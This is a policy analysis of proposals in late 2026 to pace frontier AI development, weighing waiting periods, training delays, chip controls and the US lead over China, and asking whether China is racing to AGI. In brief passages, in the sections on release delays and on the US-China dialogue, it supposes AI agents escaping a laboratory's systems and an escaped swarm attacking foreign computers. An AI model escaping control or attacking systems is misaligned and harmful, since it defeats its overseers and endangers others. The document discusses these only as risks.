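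Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The limits on progress would require government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for such agreements, and that he describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

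If the American companies all slow down together, none falls behind the others. China could still narrow the gap, so Amodei wants the United States to keep slowing China through chip controls, action against distillation and better security at American laboratories.

Verification is a weak point in plans for a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in an American company could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

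### Six weeks, 14 days and 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's "race to the top" on safety works best from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

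Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, builds a model's basic abilities. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company wants to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision.

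The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a further promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend the wait.

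Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose the new model makes research 50% faster. In a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken a little over nine days with the new model, so it loses about five days. The loss grows as AI does more of the research, because each new model then speeds up research more.

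Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effects with the group's model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Who would follow it | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Anthropic | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
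| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Anthropic | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | All American frontier developers | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | All American frontier developers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

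These are forecasts about systems nobody has built, and Lifland warns that they are very uncertain. He generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. The most surprising result, in the last row, is that putting off one training run while all other research continues barely slows a company down in this model, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

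Outsiders also have trouble checking that Anthropic gave anything up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule is harder to verify because it exempts work on alignment and security, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

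Embedded evaluators could eventually check both, but their access is still limited. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Even so, after Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

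At that pace, Anthropic could stop all work for six weeks and still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before.

### How much of the lead a delay uses up

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The table covers leads of six and twelve months, on the assumption that a slowdown delays American progress by its full length. It compares followers who continue at the same pace with followers who lose half as much time as the leader, which is roughly what would happen if they inherited half of the leader's progress.

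| American slowdown | Share passed on to followers | What remains of a 6-month lead | What remains of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | None | 4.6 months | 10.6 months |
| Six weeks | Half | 5.3 months | 11.3 months |
| One year | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One year | Half | Nothing | 6 months |
| Two years | Half | Nothing | Nothing |

A six-week delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead if followers were unaffected, and about 12% if they lost half as much time. With a 12-month lead, these shares are 12% and 6%. If Lifland is right that the pretraining delay sets the leader back only days, the leader loses far less of its lead but also gains far less time before dangerous capabilities arrive. A company can still use a short delay to fix its security before training a more valuable model.

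Amodei wants an extra year or two, but most measurements put the US lead over China at about six months. That is too short to provide even one extra year, so his plan depends heavily on slowing China at the same time.

A six-week delay is riskier for Anthropic against its American competitors, since it is about half of a three-month lead. Tech Trenches quotes a post in which Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But when Anthropic released the related Fable 5 in June, it still had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index. Its researchers could have used Mythos during those months, however, so holding back the release didn't necessarily slow their work.

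### Alexander's estimate for ordinary safety rules

Most safety laws require much less than a slowdown. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for abilities that could cause mass casualties. Scott Alexander estimates what such laws would cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

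He starts by estimating the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, a similar non-profit, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might pay $25 million for similar work, about a thousandth of what he expects it to spend on training a leading model. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for a later round of rules, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, an extra cost of 2% reduces its advantage to about 9.8 times.

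Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, a drop from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens a one-year lead by about three days and a two-year lead by about six.

This is a good reply to the claim that publishing safety policies will let China win the race, but it is less convincing about mandatory testing before release. A company can make up for a 1% cost by buying more chips, but it can't recover three weeks spent waiting for an agency's approval. His estimate of a one-to-two-year lead is also based on computing power alone, and copying has kept the measured lead shorter.

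Chip policy matters far more on the same scale. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander as saying that export controls could move the American advantage between 1.7 times and 30 times. He converts that difference into 15 to 30 months. He therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales to China.

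### Limits on research and delays in release

A December 2026 essay in ChinaTalk discusses how two policies for slowing down American developers would affect Chinese AI. A government could limit how much computing power companies use or how far they let AI automate their research. Alternatively, companies could keep developing at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them.

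A limit on computing power shortens the lead less than one might expect, because each further advance takes several times as much computing power as the one before. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of computing power, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose 3.25 months of the lead they would have without distillation. If distillation continued to close half of the gap, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 4.9. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it.

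A limit on automated research could shrink the lead more. If AI's help accounted for the whole doubling in Anthropic's pace, a ban on using it would set the company back six months over a year. That would erase a six-month lead if Chinese developers were unaffected. The waiting periods Amodei proposes would avoid most of this loss because they only postpone the use of each new model.

Delaying releases works differently. Suppose an American laboratory normally releases a model two months after finishing it, and a Chinese laboratory matches it seven months after the release. Now suppose the American laboratory waits another six months before releasing.

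| Share of the delay passed on | Chinese model matches it | Lead counted from release | Lead counted from end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | Month 9 | 7 months | 9 months |
| None | Month 9 | 1 month | 9 months |
| Half | Month 12 | 4 months | 12 months |
| All | Month 15 | 7 months | 15 months |

Delaying a model's release never shortens the American lead measured from the end of training, and it lengthens that lead if Chinese developers were relying on the released model. The lead among released models could still nearly vanish, which would look alarming in published rankings. ChinaTalk expects followers to lose about as much from six months without new models as the American laboratories do, so the balance between them might change little.

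ChinaTalk notes that delaying releases does not really slow the companies down, because their capabilities keep growing. A delay would give safety testers more time with each model and keep it from criminals for longer. But it would do little about agents escaping from a laboratory's own systems, which was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

Companies would also lose revenue in either case. According to ChinaTalk, their customers would not necessarily switch to Chinese models. The lost revenue could still make it harder for American developers to pay for chips, especially if a slowdown lasted a year or more.

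### Slowing China at the same time

The US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that may give American developers more room to slow down. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a small cluster, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Rented clusters abroad provide about a third of the computing power that China can use to train its most advanced models.

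ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect as the extra time China would take to reach a given amount of computing power. Each tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a gain of six months requires stopping about half of it. Enforcement could fall well short of that, because the rule exempts systems that only recommend content and Chinese companies have already obtained chips through intermediaries. ChinaTalk also cautions that the gap in models is likely to be narrower than the gap in computing power.

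Kyle Chan of Brookings expects limits on distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on rented chips. He told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that distillation limits affect the later training that developers use for intermediate releases, while chip limits affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, gives early signs of both. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One source thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027. Its usual schedule would put the release in January, so the delay would be about four times Anthropic's six weeks. This is one anonymous person's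 estimate, and not every developer depends as much on rented chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese hardware.

American developers could use the months gained this way for safety work without shrinking their current lead over China. If they keep racing instead of slowing down, the rule in Amodei's plan will only lengthen that lead.

### "Every month counts"

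The leaders of several American laboratories welcomed the September essay. Alberto (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, names Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters, and reports that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

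David Sacks argued for speed because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. Supporters of this view can add that automated research may make a small lead grow quickly, and that a country that slowed down just before this happened might never recover the lost months.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China, must weigh this danger against the need for safety, and has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills aimed at China's access to chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz agrees with all this and thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests.

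The reply is strong for delays of weeks. By Sacks's own figure, American developers would still lead by more than four months after a six-week delay, even if Chinese developers lost no time. The reply is weaker for the 60- to 90-day wait. If that wait delayed the most capable American systems by 3.5 to 5 months, as Lifland projects, and China was unaffected, a six-month lead might shrink to little or nothing by the time it mattered most. Congress would then need evidence that Chinese developers were slowing down too.

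Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors did not see the six-week delay as a serious loss.

Some of Sacks's allies would rather rely on lawsuits than slow development. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed Sacks's suggestion that product liability might be enough. In Part 2, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But courts can award damages only after an accident, and he does not think liability alone is enough to ensure safety.

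### Years of work and a few months of lead

Lifland raises the opposite objection. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence. No plausible US lead over China would last that long. If safety work delayed American developers by five years and Chinese developers by half as much, the slowdown would use up 30 months of lead. Reducing the risk that far would therefore require an agreement with China.

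The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the pause is serious. The United States would then try to negotiate an international slowdown similar to the project's Plan A or a related proposal called Plan S. If that failed because China was determined to race, the project would turn to Plan B, under which American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the U.S. government tried to slow China down.

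Plan B is close to what Amodei proposes now. The main difference is that he would start with Plan B and seek an agreement alongside it, while the AI Futures Project would first stop and try to get an agreement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the project accepts that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although Plan A puts international coordination first.

The two sides also disagree about what a domestic law should limit. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. He supports letting the government block dangerous models, but thinks contested decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A cap on computing power does not require judging how dangerous a model is, though companies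 could find ways to do more research with the same chips.

Häggström finds even Anthropic's voluntary steps almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring the world to the point where people can no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, and he generously assumes that no research happens during them. Lifland's median of about four weeks for the most capable systems is a third as long, so Häggström may be overestimating the delay.

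He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome whether or not its competitors do. Amodei answers that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks companies can build it safely, or how Anthropic would find out if that was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country.

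People who fear superintelligence also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. Alexander thinks safety rules impose little burden, but he has argued against asking one laboratory to stop unilaterally to raise awareness. Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have criticised his argument. Much depends on whether one company's stop would persuade others. If it didn't, competitors would soon reach the same capabilities, and the delay would last only as long as the company's lead over them.

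*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to use the threat of slowing China's AI progress to get both countries to slow down. Chip controls can serve as that bargaining tool only if Washington is willing to relax them, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place while negotiating.

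### Signs that a slowdown costs too much

Nathan Lambert, in ModelTalk, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing to a pause. Without some measurement, a company could end a slowdown whenever it claimed that China was catching up, and a government could not tell whether the claim was true. Several measurements would help:

- **The dates on which internal models reach a given level.** Embedded evaluators could run the same unpublished tests on each American laboratory's best model, released or not. Public rankings would exaggerate the loss if companies were holding finished models back.
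- **Chinese release schedules.** If Chinese flagship models keep arriving every six months while American progress slows, followers are losing little time and the lead is shrinking almost month for month.
- **Dangerous abilities, one at a time.** A Chinese model that builds software exploits or automates AI research better than any American internal model would be a more serious warning than a small change in an average score.
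- **China's usable computing power.** If the rule on rented chips stops much less than expected, American developers have fewer months to give up.

The lack of information about Chinese laboratories' internal models will remain the largest gap in this evidence. A laboratory that kept its best model private could catch up unnoticed, and a late release could result from either slower progress or longer testing.

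The smallest acceptable lead depends on what the lead is for, so governments should decide on a minimum before the slowdown starts. Suppose defenders need three months with a new model to repair the most important software, and American laboratories would need another six weeks to return to full speed if China began to catch up. The minimum lead would be 4.5 months. If American developers were six months ahead, they could lose six weeks of progress if Chinese developers carried on as before, or three months if Chinese developers lost half as much.

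## Whether China is running the same race

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on what Chinese developers are trying to do. If they mostly follow American laboratories, a slowdown would delay them somewhat too. If they are racing to build superhuman AI first, they may keep going and take the lead. China's aims also affect the chance of an agreement to delay superintelligence, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world would give up little by agreeing.

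China competes with the United States in AI. It wants its own advanced chips, more robots in its factories and foreign users for its models. Reaching AGI or superintelligence first is a narrower aim, and Chinese officials talk about it very differently from Chinese founders.

### What the government wants

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to Congress in April, Chan (2026) says the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want AI to improve as many existing industries and services as possible. Their AI Plus Initiative is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under the initiative for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both targets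 without building anything close to superintelligence.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China began with China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can lead in AI without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two Cambridge researchers who warned about race talk in 2018, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence, and that Americans who insisted it was could help start a race. The paper came out before the AI Plus targets, which fit his argument well.

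Official language leaves it unclear whether China is pursuing artificial general intelligence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Official translations use "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, which would describe any modern chatbot. Two years later Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

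Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, because a government that wanted superintelligence for military dominance might well say nothing about it. However, it would need to put a large share of the country's best chips into one project, and China's laboratories still compete with one another for chips and complain of shortages. If Beijing were racing, it would be odd to let Moonshot's flagship models fall months behind schedule for lack of computing power. These shortages are better evidence than the plans, though they can't rule out a hidden project that has priority over Moonshot.

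### What the companies want

Several Chinese founders say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim.

Chan acknowledges this talk but thinks the Chinese industry as a whole is more interested in running models cheaply, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots and cars. Spending figures support his view. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba may sincerely want superintelligence, but at that level of spending it is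 unlikely to build it first unless it finds a much cheaper method.

Amodei fears the Chinese government controlling very powerful AI. Although the state's aims differ from the companies', the government could take control of a system that Alibaba or DeepSeek had built for its own reasons. Beijing already treats the industry's leaders as national assets. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities were telling them to avoid travelling to the United States. Supporters of a lead therefore need to show only that a Chinese company might succeed, not that the state is racing. But a company with scarce chips and a fraction of its rivals' money is a much less urgent threat than a national crash programme.

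### Chips, copying and the army

The one Chinese effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is in semiconductors. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023. Chipmakers linked to Huawei and the foundry SMIC want to raise their annual output of advanced wafers from 20,000 to 100,000 within one or two years. China still can't buy the best lithography machines, which print the circuits, and Chan expects a Chinese prototype to take years to become commercially useful.

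This demand for chips fits almost any account of China's aims, because a country would need millions of them either to race to AGI or to put an AI agent in every factory and hospital. Chan also thinks American controls caused much of the urgency, since Beijing made self-sufficiency a priority after they took effect. The analyst Lizzi Lee, quoted in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), says each country wants to be sure "the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them", a defensive aim that leads to many of the same purchases as a race to AGI.

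Distillation is evidence that a company wants to catch up cheaply, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company wants to come first, because the method works only while someone else is ahead.

Chinese military purchases are also hard to interpret. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used them. These purchases are a good reason to keep advanced chips from the Chinese army, but they don't show that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, because armies everywhere, including America's, buy ordinary AI for vehicles, drones and planning.

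China's chip programme may matter most for what it would let China do later. The Politburo could decide next year to race, and a large domestic supply of chips would make that decision much more dangerous. Supporters of keeping a lead can reasonably argue that the United States should prepare for what China will be able to do as well as for what it wants today.

### Why Chinese laboratories publish their weights

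Chinese companies regularly publish their models' weights, which makes them available to Americans. Beijing would have little reason to allow this if it believed that the best model would soon bring military dominance, so the practice is some of the best evidence that China is not in a full race.

The companies have good commercial reasons to publish their weights. Chan notes that open weights have won them developers from Japan to Silicon Valley. Publishing also lets a laboratory with few chips leave some of the work of serving users to others. Liang said in 2024 that a closed developer's advantage in a fast-changing technology would be temporary, and that DeepSeek's lasting strength was its staff, whom openness helped to attract.

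Chinese diplomats began promoting open-source AI after the companies had shown that it worked. In February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek published R1, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was advocating open-source AI so that more countries could share its benefits (Global Times, *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM*, 2025). An editorial in the *Beijing Cultural Review*, a Chinese journal, made an ideological case, contrasting DeepSeek's "human-centered" openness with an American path driven by runaway capital (translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*). By September 2026 Xi was offering to set up an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large developing economies.

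Open release also suits a follower that wants to weaken the leader. Free models make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge the high prices that help pay for their next models. A company that expected to take the lead would have more reason to keep its weights private.

### Signs that Beijing may restrict release

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as quoted by The Wire China (2026), but he also warned about how AI was advancing. The outlet thinks open weights have suited both the industry and Beijing so far, and that limits may now be necessary. Xi also said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).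 After saying this to developing countries, China would find it awkward to stop sharing models with them.

Four days later the *Financial Times* ran a report headed "Beijing consults companies on ways to stop west acquiring its advanced technologies", listed in the Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China* (2026). Published weights are one obvious way for the West to acquire Chinese technology, and takeovers of Chinese start-ups, which the headline also mentions, are another.

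Companies have their own reasons to publish less. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and Alibaba already sells some of its best models only as a service. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in January 2026, and their shareholders may ask why the main product is free.

These are signs of a possible change, but Beijing has not imposed a general restriction on releasing model weights. If it did, outsiders could easily misread its motive. Beijing might restrict weights because it feared misuse, which would make everyone safer, or because it had begun to treat frontier models as strategic weapons. In either case, American testers would lose their best way to find out what Chinese models can do.

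### How China answered the call for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and a Reuters journalist asked China's foreign ministry about it on Monday. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, 2026). He didn't say whether China would slow down, or whether it thought anyone should. In June another spokesperson had said that AI should not become "an arena of confrontation" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). Guo's answer was close to a standard line, so we can infer little from it about what Beijing would accept.

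The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay hypocritical and short-sighted. Most foreign reports quoted that part, including NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) reposted the Chinese text as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a title saying that America's "tech right" has taken aim at Chinese AI with a Cold War script. The text also concedes that rapid progress in AI has brought real dangers, including loss of control, and calls them a problem for all of humanity.

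The *Global Times* editorial complains that Amodei would restrict China first and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. It argues that nobody can contain China and discuss global safety with it at the same time, and that a slowdown without China would be pointless because China supplies so much AI. Amodei agrees that global pacing needs China. He thinks pressure will get China to negotiate, whereas the newspaper predicts that pressure will keep it from doing so. The editorial gives some support to Salib's view that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, though a newspaper editorial isn't a negotiating position.

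China's security minister, Chen Yixin, published his own essay that weekend. He warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure, and he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage to hold others back, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also called for a system for managing AI security risks to be set up faster. These fears give China's government as much reason to keep up with the United States as to control AI at home.

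China's Commerce Ministry responded to an American security advisory that accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Business Standard reports that the ministry called the charge groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Limits on distillation are among the measures Amodei wants most, and the ministry's response is an early sign that they would be hard to include in a deal.

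### The dialogue since September

American and Chinese officials had begun to talk about AI before the leaders' September summit. They met in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that officials had held a first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

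Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel should let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he also expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An incident channel could be useful soon, since an escaped swarm of American agents might well attack Chinese computers, and Beijing would need to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

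Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that promise to many more decisions. Neither account includes a way for one country to check the other.

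None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The chip dispute continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue that began as part of them could end too.

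People who hope for more can point to earlier Chinese steps. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, cites the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which China signed in 2023, and a 2025 Chinese action plan for global governance. It also cites work on how leading Chinese experts set up their own counterpart to the Western safety institutes. These steps show that Beijing will discuss the danger and lets its scientists study it. They required very little of China, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit.

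### What each reading means for a lead

| If China is ... | An American slowdown | The main use of a US lead | An agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not racing to AGI | Costs little | Time to prepare for misuse of open models | Cheap for China, but perhaps not a priority |
| Following fast without racing | Slows China partly | Time for testing and defence before followers arrive | Possible if China isn't locked into second place |
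| Racing to AGI | May cost its full length | Keeping China from getting there first | Needs strong verification |

If China isn't racing, the political argument for a lead is much less urgent, and American developers could slow down for longer than Amodei suggests. The worst mistake would then be to frighten China into racing. An agreement might still take a long time, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously would lose little from a ban but would also have little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to get one.

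If Chinese companies are following fast, American developers partly set the pace for both countries. This is a reason to slow the followers rather than race ahead of them. The risk is that China may not remain a follower. If AI begins to automate research and the leader pulls away, Chinese officials could conclude this is their last chance to compete.

Amodei's case is strongest if China is in a full race. Chip controls would then matter a great deal, and even a slowdown of a few months could give up most of the present lead. But Katzke and Futerman's warnings about war and loss of control would also apply most directly, since each government would believe that it must not come second. An agreement would still be necessary even with a lead, and the race would make it harder to reach.

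The evidence up to November 2026 best fits a strategy of fast-following. The Chinese state is pushing hard for AI adoption and domestic chips, while a few companies aim for AGI with budgets and methods that keep them behind. Beijing could change course quickly. The clearest signs would be a national project that took chips and staff from competing laboratories, together with a sudden end to published model weights and research papers.
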